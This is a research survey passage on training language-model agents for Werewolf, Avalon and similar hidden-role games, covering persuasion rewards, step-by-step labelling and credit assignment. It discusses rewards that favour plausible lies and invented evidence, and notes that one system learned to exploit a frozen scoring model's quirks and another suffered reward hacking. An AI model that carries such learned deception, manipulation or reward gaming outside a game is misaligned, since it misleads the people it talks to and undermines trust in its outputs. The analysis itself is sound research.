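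L = ρ E[log Σ exp Q(*s*, *z*) − Q(*s*, *z*ᵈ)] + ½ E[(Q − BQ)²].

The sum runs over all six tactics, *z*ᵈ is the tactic in the record, and BQ is the estimate calculated from the reward and the next position. The first part lowers the estimates of tactics that GPT-4 rarely used relative to those it used often, and ρ sets how strongly it does so. The second part makes the estimates match what happened in the recorded games. The policy is therefore more likely to choose tactics that led to good results in GPT-4's games, and less likely to choose ones that GPT-4 seldom tried.

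The researchers tested the policy in a five-player game. It controlled the tactics of one agent running on Gemini, while the other players formed beliefs but used no explicit tactic:

| How the agent chose its tactic | Win rate with Gemini players | Win rate with GPT-4 players |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit tactic | 40% | 32% |
| At random | 37% | 32% |
| The language model chose | 62% | 37% |
| The trained policy chose | 70% | 50% |

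A tactic helped only when it suited the situation. The benefit of training a policy to choose the tactic is less certain, because Jin and colleagues ran only 30 games per setting. The trained policy won about two more games than the language model's own choice with Gemini players, and about four more with GPT-4 players. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller difference across 500 games with mixed teams, with an overall win rate of 48.5% for the trained policy and 45.9% for the language model's choice.

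The policy also brought play closer to equilibrium in the three-player game that Jin and colleagues had analyzed. They added up how much each player could gain by switching to a best reply, a total that is zero in an equilibrium. With Gemini, the total fell from 1.30 for a simple prompted agent to 1.07 with the trained policy. With GPT-4, it fell from 1.43 to 1.13.

Each speech this method produces follows one of six familiar tactics. Some speech, such as an open question to the group, doesn't clearly fit any of them. Jin and colleagues call the hand-made list a major limitation. The policy learns to prefer deceptive tactics from the list wherever they lead to more wins.

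### Labelling speeches one at a time

In *Multi-agent KTO*, the program labels each of an agent's actions as desirable or unacceptable. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then makes the desirable actions more likely and the unacceptable ones less likely. KTO needs only one labelled answer to a prompt, while many similar methods need both a better and a worse one. This suits a game where a player speaks once in each situation.

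The researchers label night actions and votes by rules. Poisoning a Werewolf is desirable for the Witch, and villagers should vote together against a Werewolf. Speeches go through two other tests:

- **Votes against the speaker.** If the others vote a player out, the program takes this as a sign that the player spoke badly. The standard is stricter for special roles such as the Seer and the Witch, whose speeches are unacceptable if most villagers vote against them.
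- **A fact check.** A strong language model such as GPT-4o looks for contradictions within the speech and with the events of the game.

Suppose a player says, "I'm the Seer, and player 4 is goldwater." Among experienced players, "goldwater" means a player the Seer has checked and found innocent. Even if the claim is true, the speech counts as unacceptable if most villagers vote against the speaker, which may happen because a Werewolf spoke later and was more convincing. A Werewolf who makes the same claim and survives the vote passes the first test. The fact check can catch a player who misreports a death or an earlier vote, but the public record may not disprove a false claim to be the Seer.

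These labels favour speeches that fit the public record and don't attract votes. A real Seer can give such a speech by presenting the evidence more clearly, while a Werewolf has to lie plausibly.

The researchers compared this method with labels based only on the game's result, which mark every action in a won game as desirable and every action in a lost game as unacceptable. Both versions started from a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate expert players. The table gives their win rates against three opponents. The trained-policy agent follows Wu and colleagues' design.

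| Version | GPT-4o | Trained-policy agent | Imitation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 56% | 42% | 50% |
| Labels from the result | 55% | 37% | 47% |
| Step-by-step labels | 63% | 45% | 52% |

Labels from the result didn't improve the imitation model, but step-by-step labels helped somewhat. The paper reports average win rates of 54.5% for step-by-step labels and 45.8% for labels from the result, but these include games between the two versions. Against the three opponents in the table, the averages are 53.3% and 46.3%. If each pairing had 100 games, as in the paper's main tournament, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in twelve. The step-by-step version also won 58% of its games against the other. But its labels covered votes and night actions too, so the comparison doesn't show how much the labels for speeches contributed.

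Because votes are listeners' reactions, the labels depend on who else is playing. The researchers filled their training games with a mixture of models, including GPT-4o, Claude and several imitation models. They also trained a version on the same number of examples from games in which the imitation model played only against itself. This version won 62% of its games against the imitation model, compared with 52% for the version trained with mixed players. But it won only 44% against GPT-4o, compared with 63% for the mixed version. Training on one kind of listener and opponent seems to have taught it habits that worked mainly against that model.

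The labels had less effect on how human the agent sounded. In games with experienced players, people judged whether each other participant was human or AI. They were right about GPT-4o 76.6% of the time, a 72-billion-parameter imitation model 53.0%, and the same model after KTO training 48.9%, so most of the human style came from imitating people.

### Scoring the next player's reply

A vote comes after many speeches, so it is weak evidence of any one speech's effect. Zhang, Ye and colleagues instead look at what the next player says. They treat each speech as a move in a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which a leader acts first, knowing that a follower will see the move and respond. The speaker is the leader, and the next player to speak is the follower.

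The system scores a speech in several steps:

1. A commercial language model, such as GPT-4o, writes three replies that the speaker would like to hear from the next player and three that the speaker wouldn't. It also drafts a speech.
2. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the Refiner, rewrites the draft in eight ways.
3. A frozen 72-billion-parameter model, the Measurer, reads the game with each rewrite added and calculates how likely the next player would be to give each of the six replies.
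4. GRPO compares the eight scores and makes the better rewrites more likely.

The reward for a rewrite *u* is

R(*u*) = Σ log P(*w*ₖ | *u*) − Σ log P(*b*ₖ | *u*),

where the *w*ₖ are the three wanted replies, the *b*ₖ are the three unwanted ones, and P is the Measurer's probability. Any exact reply has a tiny probability, but only the differences between rewrites matter. If one rewrite makes each wanted reply twice as likely as another does and each unwanted reply half as likely, its reward is higher by 6 × log 2, or about 4.2.

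The Measurer never plays the game. During training, it receives the next player's true role, so it can estimate how a Werewolf or a Villager would respond. Each training example is a single turn from a recorded game, so the Refiner can't get more reward by prolonging the game, as an agent can when it gets a fixed reward for each correct vote.

In one Werewolf game, a Seer has just learned that player 5 is a Werewolf. In the draft utterance, the Seer announces this openly, saying "I am the Seer." The Refiner removes the claim, which would have made the Seer a target that night. In the refined version, the Seer hides the real reason for accusing player 5 and argues from the previous day's discussion, where player 5 had backed another player's accusation. The Seer calls this "passive confirmation" a "classic pack tactic", then asks player 3, whom the Seer knows to be innocent, for an opinion.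 Player 3 agrees and promises to vote for player 5.

The researchers added the Refiner to several existing agents and ran 500 games of each type, mixing the agents at random. ReAct is a simple agent that reasons in words before it acts, and Strategist is an Avalon agent that writes strategies as code and searches through them.

| Game and agent | Win rate without Refiner | Win rate with Refiner |
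|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, ReAct | 35.0% | 39.7% |
| Werewolf, LSPO | 38.6% | 44.7% |
| Avalon, ReAct | 48.7% | 56.4% |
| Avalon, Strategist | 57.4% | 61.3% |
| One Night Werewolf, ReAct | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| One Night Werewolf, Jin and colleagues' policy | 48.5% | 51.5% |

The effect was larger when a whole team used the Refiner. A village of ReAct agents won 18% of 50 Werewolf games against ReAct Werewolves without the Refiner, and 52% with it. Asking the same 7-billion-parameter model to make the drafts more persuasive, without training it, raised the win rate only to 22%, so most of the improvement came from training rather than from the second draft.

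Most of the improvement came from rewarding the wanted replies. The village won 46% of its games when the reward was based only on those, and 18%, the same as without the Refiner, when it was based only on avoiding the unwanted replies. The second result makes sense because a speech can make three particular objections less likely while the listener still objects in other words.

The reward counts only the next player's reply, although the village's decision depends on everyone's vote. Zhang, Ye and colleagues argue that an utterance's effect spreads, because a player who agrees influences the following speaker and early agreement can look like a consensus. One of their examples shows why the next reply can also be misleading. In an Avalon game, a Minion of Mordred asks the others to approve a quest team that includes the Minion. The draft message, a plain appeal for trust, is rewritten as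 an argument that the quest will be informative whether it passes or fails. The next speaker, the Assassin, agrees, but already knows that the Minion is on the same side and so has good reason to support the team anyway. This public support might sway the good players, but it doesn't show that the argument persuaded anyone.

The researchers checked whether real replies moved in the intended direction by measuring how similar the next player's reply was to the wanted ones. They used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. The similarity rose from 0.53 before training to 0.73 afterwards. Part of this increase could come from shared subject matter, since a speech that focuses on player 5 makes replies about player 5 more likely, whether they agree or not.

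Training also made the speeches longer. Zhang, Ye and colleagues think the Refiner adds rhetorical detail to raise its reward, and suggest a penalty for length. The reward may also encourage speakers to address questions to the next player, as the Seer does in the example, because it depends only on that player's reply.

Some evidence suggests that the speeches influence people and not only the Measurer. Sixteen volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six AI agents. Adding the Refiner raised ReAct's win rate from 20.7% to 28.8% and lowered the average number of human votes against it from 1.58 to 1.08 per game. Each type of agent appeared about 80 times, so the difference is only six or seven wins.

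### Counting changed votes

The influence reward from Zhang and colleagues' *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* uses what other players do after a message. The agent states privately what it wants the message to achieve, such as votes against a particular player. The reward is

R_inf = (1/|E|) Σ m(*u*, *A*, *z*).

Here, *E* is the set of messages that the program scores, *u* is the agent's aim, *A* is what the other players do next, and *z* is the true roles. The measure *m* depends on the game and the side. For the village in Werewolf, it measures whether the others follow the agent towards exiling a Werewolf. For the Werewolves, it measures whether villagers suspect each other or avoid voting for Werewolves. It scores decisions, unlike the speaking reward in Sarkar and colleagues' Among Us experiment, which measures changes in beliefs.

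Zhang and colleagues tested this idea most directly in Avalon. The agent sees a game in progress and a proposed quest team, and must move the vote toward either approval or rejection. The other players vote once without hearing from the agent, then again after it writes one public message. The reward depends on whether the team is approved or rejected as intended, and on how many of the other players changed their votes in that direction.

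Suppose the agent wants a five-player group to reject a team and says, "Player 2 was on the quest that failed, so we shouldn't send them again." Before the message, three of the four other players approve the team, which is enough for a majority. Afterwards, only two do. The share of other players voting to reject has risen by 25 percentage points, and the group now rejects the team. If all four had approved at first and three afterwards, the shift would have been the same, but the team would still have gone ahead.

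The researchers compared how often the result matched the intended direction in the first and last 20 steps of training. It improved for all five models:

| Model | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.6 |

The other players also changed their votes in the intended direction more often. The experiment held a vote before the message, which separates players whom the agent persuaded from those who already agreed. Listeners might change some votes after any message, but this would affect the start and end of training alike, so it can't easily explain the improvement. The improvement also didn't require longer messages, since DeepSeek-7B's became shorter, unlike the Refiner's. Zhang and colleagues also trained vote steering by a Minion in One Night Werewolf, which improved less consistently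 across models.

The experiment doesn't show why the messages worked. Zhang and colleagues mention evidence, clear wording, repetition, confidence and quirks of particular models as possible reasons. A test with new listeners or edited messages could distinguish between them.

In a full game, players normally vote only once after a discussion, so we can't see how they would have voted without a given message. If everyone already suspects player 4, an agent that calls for votes against player 4 can appear influential without changing anyone's vote. The reward then favours joining a majority already forming. The reward is least informative when several teammates make the same accusation, because all of them can receive credit for the same votes.

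Influence can also hurt a team if the agent aims it at the wrong player. When Zhang and colleagues asked untrained village-side models to plan their influence without keeping a record of suspects, Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21% to 12%. With both the plan and the record, it rose to 34%. Planning alone raised the other four models' win rates by 2 to 9 percentage points. The village's version of the influence reward reduces this problem during training, because it rewards the agent for being followed only when this leads towards a real Werewolf.

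### Cost, listeners and truth

Suppose a Villager correctly suspects that player 4 is a Werewolf. The Villager could point to player 4's voting record, or falsely claim to be the Seer and to have checked player 4. The methods differ in the resources they need and in how they would reward these two speeches.

| Method | Main cost | Dependence on listeners | Can the false speech earn as much? |
|---|---|---|---|
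| Points for claims | A comparison with the true roles | None | Yes, if the points are only for naming player 4 |
| Choice of tactic | Recorded full games | Through the result of the game | Yes, if the village wins |
| Step-by-step labels | Full games and fact checks | Through votes against the speaker | Yes, unless the fact check catches it |
| Next player's reply | Six probabilities from a large model for each rewrite | On one frozen model | Yes, if the wanted replies become as likely |
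| Influence reward | Other players' decisions after each message | On the players in the training games | Yes, if the others follow |

Awarding points for claims takes the least computation. Scoring the next reply takes more, but the program doesn't have to finish a game for every speech. With eight rewrites, the Measurer calculates 48 probabilities, each in a single pass without writing any text. Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained the Refiner for each game in about 50 hours on four graphics processors. In the Avalon test, eight messages about the same team would need 32 votes from the four other players, plus four votes without a message. In a full game, the votes happen anyway, but the program has to keep playing until they do.

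Because the Measurer is frozen, its scores are consistent, but the Refiner can also learn to exploit its quirks. The tests with people and with other commercial models make it unlikely that the Refiner learned only such quirks. With the influence reward, the listeners actually vote, but they may still all be copies of the same model. The self-play result from *Multi-agent KTO* suggests that a varied group of listeners is safer.

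When the reward depends on listeners, the false speech may even earn more than the true one. A claim to have checked player 4 is stronger evidence than a voting record, at least until the real Seer objects. The crewmates in Among Us invented evidence under a similar reward. Checking the accusation against player 4's actual role doesn't solve this problem, because both speeches accuse the right player.

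A program could also check the reasons, since it has a record of what each player has seen. For instance, it could take points from a Villager who reports a night check that never happened. Zhang and colleagues suggest truthfulness as one constraint on influence rewards outside games. In Werewolf, the designer would have to decide which lies to allow, because the same penalty would discourage a Villager from posing as the Seer to draw the Werewolves' attack.

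## How is credit for a team's result divided among turns and players?

A reward for a single speech goes to the speaker. A win is harder to divide because it belongs to a whole team and follows dozens of speeches, votes and night actions. The training algorithm has to divide the result among turns and players, which is known as credit assignment. The simplest algorithms give every turn the same share.

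### The same number for every turn

GRPO turns each game's reward into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

Here r_i is the reward in game *i*, and the mean and standard deviation (std) are taken over all the games in its group. Suppose a Villager plays four games from the same start and wins one. Their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The won game gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each lost game gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

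Training assigns the same number to everything the Villager said and did in a game. If the Villager accused its own Seer on the first day of the won game, training makes that accusation more likely, with the same weight as the vote that won the game. If it argued correctly against a Werewolf in one of the lost games, training makes that argument less likely.

These mistakes even out only over many games. If accusing the Seer lowers the village's chance of winning from 25% to 15%, the accusation gets +1.73 in 15% of games and −0.58 in the other 85%, or about −0.23 on average. The average has the right sign but is small compared with the single-game values.

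The size of the advantage also depends on how rare wins are. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the agent plays each deal eight times, which gives these values if we ignore the penalty for unreadable answers:

| Wins out of eight | Each won game | Each lost game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no won games, or 0 | no lost games, or 0 |

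A single lucky win from a difficult deal therefore has a large effect on the policy and reinforces any mistakes the agent made in that game. Replaying the same deal removes some of the luck by keeping the roles and seats fixed. But the other players generate new speeches and votes each time, so an agent can still win because a teammate happened to play well.

### A separate number for each turn

A critic makes it possible to separate the turns, because it estimates the village's chance of winning before and after each one. The basic quantity is the temporal-difference error,

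δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

V(s_t) is the critic's estimate at the agent's turn *t*, r_t is any reward that arrives before its next turn, and γ is the discount. With γ = 1 and a reward only at the end, the error is simply the change in the estimated chance of winning. In the example, the won game might look like this:

| The Villager's turn | Estimate at this turn | Estimate at the next turn | Error |
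|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses the Seer | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Votes for a Werewolf, whom the village exiles | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.35 |
| Votes for the last Werewolf, and the village wins | 0.60 | game over, reward 1 | +0.40 |

The accusation now has a negative number although the village won. But the critic could be wrong, so most PPO systems don't rely on a single change in its estimate. They use generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds later errors with decreasing weights:

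A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, a turn gets only its own error. At 1, with γ = 1, it gets the final result minus the critic's estimate at that turn, so the critic only provides a baseline. The same game gives quite different advantages:

| The Villager's turn | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses the Seer | −0.15 | +0.13 | +0.49 | +0.60 |
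| First exile | +0.35 | +0.55 | +0.71 | +0.75 |
| Last exile | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |

Wu and colleagues train the Thinker with γ = 1.0 and λ = 0.9. With these settings, the Villager would still get +0.49 for accusing its own Seer, because the win follows so soon. This doesn't mean that the Thinker learns to accuse Seers, because if the critic's estimates are right, later errors average out to zero and the accusation's credit averages −0.15 over many games, whatever the value of λ. A high λ makes the credit vary more from game to game, while a low λ makes training depend more on a critic that may be wrong.

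The critic also needs access to the hidden roles if its estimate is to fall as soon as the Villager accuses the Seer. The training program can provide this access because players never see the critic's estimates. With only the Villager's view, the critic couldn't distinguish an accusation against the Seer from one against a Werewolf, and its estimate might not fall until the Seer was dead.

Even with a perfect critic, the error includes the effects of other players' speeches, votes and night actions between the Villager's turns, so it doesn't isolate the effect of what the Villager did. If a teammate quickly defends the Seer, the estimate falls less, and the Villager loses less credit for the same accusation.

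### Critics for hidden-role games

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepRole, the first Avalon agent with a successful critic. DeepRole can't talk and only proposes teams, votes and plays quests. It searches for good moves with counterfactual regret minimization, which LSPO later used for Werewolf. Searching to the end of every game would take too long, so DeepRole stops early and uses neural networks as its critic to estimate how the game will go from there.

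A five-player game has 60 possible assignments of roles. DeepRole's networks take the probability of each assignment, given the public moves so far, and estimate the good team's chance of winning under each. The networks learned from games DeepRole played against itself. In online games with people, DeepRole did better than human players as both a teammate and an opponent. Its method is harder to apply to language agents because a free conversation has far more possible moves than a team vote.

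DeceptionNet was an attempt to add a critic to an agent that talks. It was an entry in the 2025 competition that *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes, and it played Secret Mafia, a six-player game much like Werewolf. A frozen language model and fixed rules extract accusations, defences and other signals from the conversation, and further networks turn these into estimates of each player's role. The policy then chooses votes, night actions and one of eight kinds of talk, such as accusing a player, claiming a role or staying silent. The critic is an additional output called the value head.

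The critic never contributed to the agent that competed. DeceptionNet first learned by imitating 300 examples generated with simple rules. Its developer then tried PPO in self-play, but the agent kept getting worse than the imitation version, so he abandoned this stage. He gives four reasons:

- The policy drifted towards invalid targets for its votes and speeches.
- Most decisions had no short-term feedback.
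- The language model that wrote the speeches leaked roles, which gave the agent misleading evidence to learn from.
- The opponents kept changing, because they were copies of the agent itself.

The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered most, so it is weak evidence against critics in particular. But the last reason is a general problem. A critic estimates the chance of winning against the players it has learned from. Suppose only real Seers have claimed the role so far, and the critic values a position with such a claim at 0.6. The Werewolves then learn to make false claims, and the village's true chance falls to 0.45. Until the critic's estimate adjusts, a villager who helps a false Seer gain support gets credit for improving the village's position.

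PPO trains the critic along with the policy, but in self-play the opponents also change with every update, so the critic's estimates lag behind. GRPO avoids this lag by using the average reward of the current games as its baseline, but it gives all of a player's turns in a game the same credit.

A strong language model can also judge individual turns without training on the game, as in the fact check from *Multi-agent KTO*. It assesses whether a speech looks sensible, whereas a learned critic estimates how much the speech changes the chance of winning.

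### Credit for turns and words in One Model, All Roles

*One Model, All Roles* combines a learned critic with a language-model judge. One language model controls every player in a game of Werewolf, and the reward depends on which side wins. Ordinary PPO would treat everything a player says during the game as one very long text and propagate the final reward back through thousands of tokens, which would make the advantages very noisy.

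The method therefore calculates advantages in two stages:

1. It treats each turn as a single step. The critic's estimate at the turn's last token stands for the value of the whole turn. The final reward goes to the last turn, and GAE passes it back to the earlier ones.
2. It treats each turn's advantage as a reward at the end of that turn. GAE then runs again within the turn to give every token its own advantage.

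If the first stage assigns −0.15 to an accusation, the second stage passes that number back through the words of that speech, so the speech's credit doesn't come directly from the words of later speeches. The training setup also includes a decay factor of 0.9 per turn. If this is an ordinary discount, about 66% of the final reward reaches the first of five turns. The Thinker uses γ = 1, so it doesn't discount early turns this way.

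The researchers used PPO because GRPO compares results within a group, which makes little sense when the group is the players in one game. In a nine-player game with three Werewolves, a Werewolf win would give each Werewolf +1.41 and each villager −0.71, and a village win would reverse the signs. The result would count twice as much for a Werewolf only because its team is half the size. The numbers would also be the same in every game with the same winner, however well anyone played.

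The judge, GPT-5, checks whether each turn sounds natural for a player, contains some reasoning and follows the required format. It also looks for common failures, such as repeating the game's instructions or mixing languages. A turn that fails gets a turn-level reward of zero, even if the team wins.

This filter removes bad text more reliably than bad play. A fluent, well-argued accusation against the village's own Seer would pass. As the paper describes the rule, a turn that fails the filter in a lost game would also get zero when it might otherwise have gotten a negative value, so some bad turns could go unpenalized. The paper doesn't test the filter separately from the other safeguards.

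Reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way the designer didn't want, remained a problem despite the filter. Here, poor turns got credit for a win. The researchers stopped training if the hacking became severe, if a large share of turns failed the filter, or if the model's choices kept becoming more random. They don't describe individual runs or say how many they stopped early, so we don't know how long training can continue before it has to stop.

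### When teammates share one reward

Team games require dividing credit among players as well as among each player's turns. The usual solution is to give everyone on the team the same reward, so a Villager who was silent all game earns as much for a win as the Seer who found both Werewolves.

An important advantage of a shared reward is that a player who sacrifices itself still benefits if its team wins. *One Model, All Roles* weakens this advantage by giving players who leave the game early only 75% of the reward. Suppose a Werewolf expects to survive, and its team has a 60% chance of winning. Sacrificing itself increases its expected reward only if the team's chance rises above 80%, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Without the reduction, any increase in the team's chance would be enough.

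When one model plays both sides, the two teams also need different baselines. Suppose the Werewolves win 70% of games, and a win earns 1 and a loss 0:

| | Baseline | Win | Loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves, common baseline | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Village, common baseline | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Werewolves, own baseline | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Village, own baseline | 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 | 0 |

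With the common baseline, training tends to reinforce whatever the Werewolves say and discourage whatever the village says. Over enough games this cancels out, because a model can't make all its possible speeches more likely at once, but it adds noise to each update. Wang and colleagues describe the solution as role-conditioned advantage estimation:

A_p = R_p − b_p.

R_p is the reward of a player in role *p*, and b_p is the average reward for that role. The program can update the average after each game, for example by moving it 5% of the way towards the latest reward.

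Wang and colleagues use a separate baseline for each role in two-player games, where each role is a whole side. In Werewolf, separate baselines for the Seer, the Doctor and the Villagers would often add nothing, because these roles have the same average reward when every game includes all of them and the only reward is for the team's win. Separate baselines become useful within a team when roles have their own bonuses, or when the agent plays only one seat and helps its team more in some roles than in others. Even then, a baseline only corrects for the role's usual result and doesn't show which teammate caused a particular win.

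With role baselines, most games also provide little training signal once one side nearly always wins. With rewards of 1 and −1, a village that loses 95% of its games has a baseline of −0.9. Each loss then has an advantage of only −0.1 and hardly changes the policy.

Wang and colleagues' method, Dual-scale Evolutionary Policy Training (DEPT), detects this situation and changes the baseline. It keeps one average that reacts quickly to new results and another that reacts slowly. If the two agree and the results have become predictable, it treats learning as stalled. It then moves the baseline for the usual result towards the highest value the fast average has reached, and the baseline for the rare result towards the lowest.

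Suppose the village's fast average once reached 0.2, and DEPT weights this value and the current baseline equally. The baseline for a loss then rises from −0.9 to −0.35, which changes the advantage of a loss from −0.1 to −0.65. Losses therefore push the policy away from its usual play much more strongly. A rare win keeps its advantage of +1.9 if −0.9 is also the lowest average so far.

In three two-player language games, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DEPT won 57%, 32% and 34% of its games against commercial models. The same model trained with SPIRAL, which uses role baselines without DEPT's correction, won 46%, 17% and 28%. But DEPT would discourage a losing village's good speeches as well as its bad ones, because they all share one result.

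### Training a whole side from one game

In their full-game experiments, Zhang and colleagues let the trained model play every role on one side. After each game, the program turns each player's prompts and answers into a separate training example, which contains only what that player knew. A game with four villagers therefore provides four examples. The model can learn to share findings as the Seer and to respond to them as the other villagers.

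Zhang and colleagues' reward combines belief and influence rewards with points for events such as exiling a Werewolf. It also penalizes unreadable answers and illegal disclosures, but it doesn't reward winning. They share side-level scores among the players where they consider this appropriate, so each player's credit depends on which scores are shared.

Suppose four villagers name the Werewolves with F1 scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. If each villager's reward is its own score, the first gets three times as much as each of the others. If they share the average, all four get 0.45, and the three who answered poorly benefit from the good answer. A belief score is easy to assign to the right player, so sharing it would discard useful information. An exile is harder to credit to one player because it usually needs several.

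Training the whole side together also makes it easier for agents to develop conventions that work only among themselves, as Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates did in Among Us.

He and colleagues compared their single-seat training with a version in which the model played all the seats on its team. The win rates against Gemma were:

| Trained seats | Training games, 180 updates | New games |
|---|---|---|
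| One seat | 81.1% | 54.4% after 180 updates |
| Whole team | 80.3% | 46.7% after 120 updates |

The single-seat and whole-team versions did equally well on the training games. He et al. conclude that training one seat works better on new games, but the 54.4% is the main run's best result. The ten smaller single-seat runs averaged about 46%, similar to the whole-team version.

In theory, the single-seat version has an advantage in assigning credit. The seat, the role and the teammates' policies are the same in all eight games of a group, so the group average estimates how well the team usually does when the trained model plays that seat. If the team does better than that average in one game, the model's own choices are one likely reason, although the other players' choices also vary between games.

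### What would have happened otherwise?

A more direct way to measure a player's contribution is to ask how the team would have done without it. A difference reward does this by comparing two results:

D_i = G − G_{−i}.

G is the team's actual result, and G_{−i} is the result the team would have had if player *i* had done something neutral, such as abstaining, while everyone else acted as before.

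The program can often calculate a vote's immediate effect exactly. Suppose four villagers vote for a Werewolf called Kathleen, and the two Werewolves vote for a villager called Shirley. If any one villager had abstained, Kathleen would still have lost by three votes to two. Each villager's difference reward for the exile is therefore zero, even though the village needed most of their votes. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this problem by averaging a player's contribution over all the orders in which the players could have joined. Each of the four villagers would get a quarter of the credit.

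A counterfactual baseline compares what a player did with its own alternatives instead of a neutral action. The best-known version is COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), introduced in 2018, which uses

A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a′_i) Q(s, (a_{−i}, a′_i)).

Q is a critic's estimate of the team's reward when the players take the joint action *a* in position *s*. The sum runs over every action a′_i that player *i* could have taken, weighted by its probability under the player's policy π_i. The other players' actions, a_{−i}, stay fixed.

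Suppose Kathleen and Laura are the Werewolves. Two villagers vote for Kathleen, a third votes for Laura, and both Werewolves vote for Shirley. If the fourth villager votes for Kathleen, the village exiles her and has an 80% chance of winning. If the villager votes for Laura, then Kathleen, Laura and Shirley tie with two votes each, and the village's chance is 40%. If the villager is equally likely to cast either vote, the baseline is the average of the two chances, 0.6, so voting for Kathleen gets +0.2 and voting for Laura gets −0.2. A fixed reward for voting against Werewolves would be the same for both votes.

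Speeches are much harder to compare in this way. Changing one speech can change everything the other players say afterwards, so the program would have to replay the rest of the game or rely on a critic. Replays are also noisy. With eight continuations after the real speech and eight after a neutral one, the difference in win rates has a standard error of about 25 percentage points if each side wins half the time, which is surely larger than the effect of most speeches.

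The choice of a neutral speech matters too. A player who says nothing in Werewolf may look suspicious, so almost any speech could seem useful compared with silence. It would be fairer to compare several speeches the agent might have given, as COMA does with actions.

Xu, Wu, Jin, Zhang, He and their colleagues don't use a difference reward for the team's win in their training methods for Werewolf and Avalon, and neither does *One Model, All Roles*. DeepRole and LSPO use a related idea, counterfactual regret minimization, which compares each available move with the player's current strategy while keeping the other players' strategies fixed. This works because DeepRole has only a few kinds of moves and LSPO first sorts speeches into clusters.

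Two methods apply a counterfactual comparison to free speech, but neither measures the effect on winning. In Zhang and colleagues' Avalon test, the other players vote on a team with and without the agent's message. The Refiner from *The Stackelberg Speaker* compares eight versions of a speech, but only by the next player's likely reply. One competition entry in *MINDGAMES* used "counterfactual updates" in training, but only for the strategy game Colonel Blotto and the word game Codenames, and the description doesn't explain how the updates worked.

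Another competition team, In2AI, assigned credit by following the links between teammates' actions. In Codenames, one player gives a clue and a teammate guesses words from it, so the two actions shared the credit for the guess. If the teammate's answer was unreadable, In2AI left the clue out of training because there was no way to tell whether it was good. The team also gave actions less credit in lost games than in won ones. Its 8-billion-parameter model came first in both divisions for the games without hidden roles, although the team also used varied opponents and other techniques.

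A similar rule in Werewolf could link the Seer's announcement to the votes that follow it. But a villager may vote for the same player as the Seer for unrelated reasons, whereas a Codenames guesser has to work from the clue.

### Why do trained villagers repeat their Seer?

The game in which He and colleagues' villagers copied their Seer, Michelle, shows why it matters who gets credit. Michelle said she was leaning towards voting for Kathleen and Laura, whom she accused of targeting Shirley. All four villagers then voted for Kathleen. Three of the four won without contributing an argument of their own.

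The agents had no reason to free-ride, although this behavior looks like free-riding, in which a player leaves the work to others because it will share the benefit. Their reward depended only on the result and on giving readable answers. It didn't penalize original arguments, so a villager couldn't increase its reward by withholding a useful one.

The training setup also makes free-riding less likely. The villager trained with frozen teammates, so it couldn't learn to rely on other trained villagers. Four trained villagers played together only in the tests. A villager might still have learned to rely on a frozen Seer, but those Seers announced their findings in only 35% of their speeches.

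Repeating the Seer can also help the village agree on which Werewolf to exile first. Michelle named two suspects, and both were Werewolves. If all four villagers believed her but each chose between Kathleen and Laura at random, they would split two against two in 37.5% of cases. With both Werewolves voting for Shirley, that split would produce a three-way tie. In this game, all four villagers voted for the suspect Michelle had named first. Repeating her words may have helped by showing that everyone had accepted the same plan, although a short "I'll vote for Kathleen" would have been clearer.

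Repetition is also a problem because the villagers may keep useful information to themselves. Under this game's rules, one of the three who copied Michelle was the Witch. All six players were still alive, so the Witch had probably saved the Werewolves' victim, who was almost certainly innocent. Announcing this could have helped the village, but it would also have exposed the Witch. Shirley even repeated that the others were targeting "Shirley", when she could have used her knowledge of her own role to defend herself.

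The measurements over the whole training run support coordination more than free-riding. The first row in this table includes speeches by both sides:

| | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches that nearly copy an earlier one | 19% | 43% | 24% |
| Votes by the village side for a hidden enemy, training games | 63% | 82% | 91% |
| Village side's win rate against Gemma, all six games | 44% | 61% | 66% |

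Between the last two measurements, copying fell by almost half while voting and results improved, so the villagers didn't need to repeat whole speeches to coordinate. They may have used shorter stock phrases instead, since phrases such as "I'm leaning toward" a named player became twice as common in the training games. However, this fall in copying comes from a single run, and the ten smaller runs all ended with near-copies making up 45% to 59% of speeches.

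Agreement also doesn't explain all of the village's improvement. After imitation alone, all the villagers voted for the same Werewolf on the first day in 15 of 60 games, and they won 9 of those 15. After 180 updates, they won 36 of the 37 games in which they agreed in this way. The villagers must also have become better at finding the second Werewolf, or at surviving long enough to do so.

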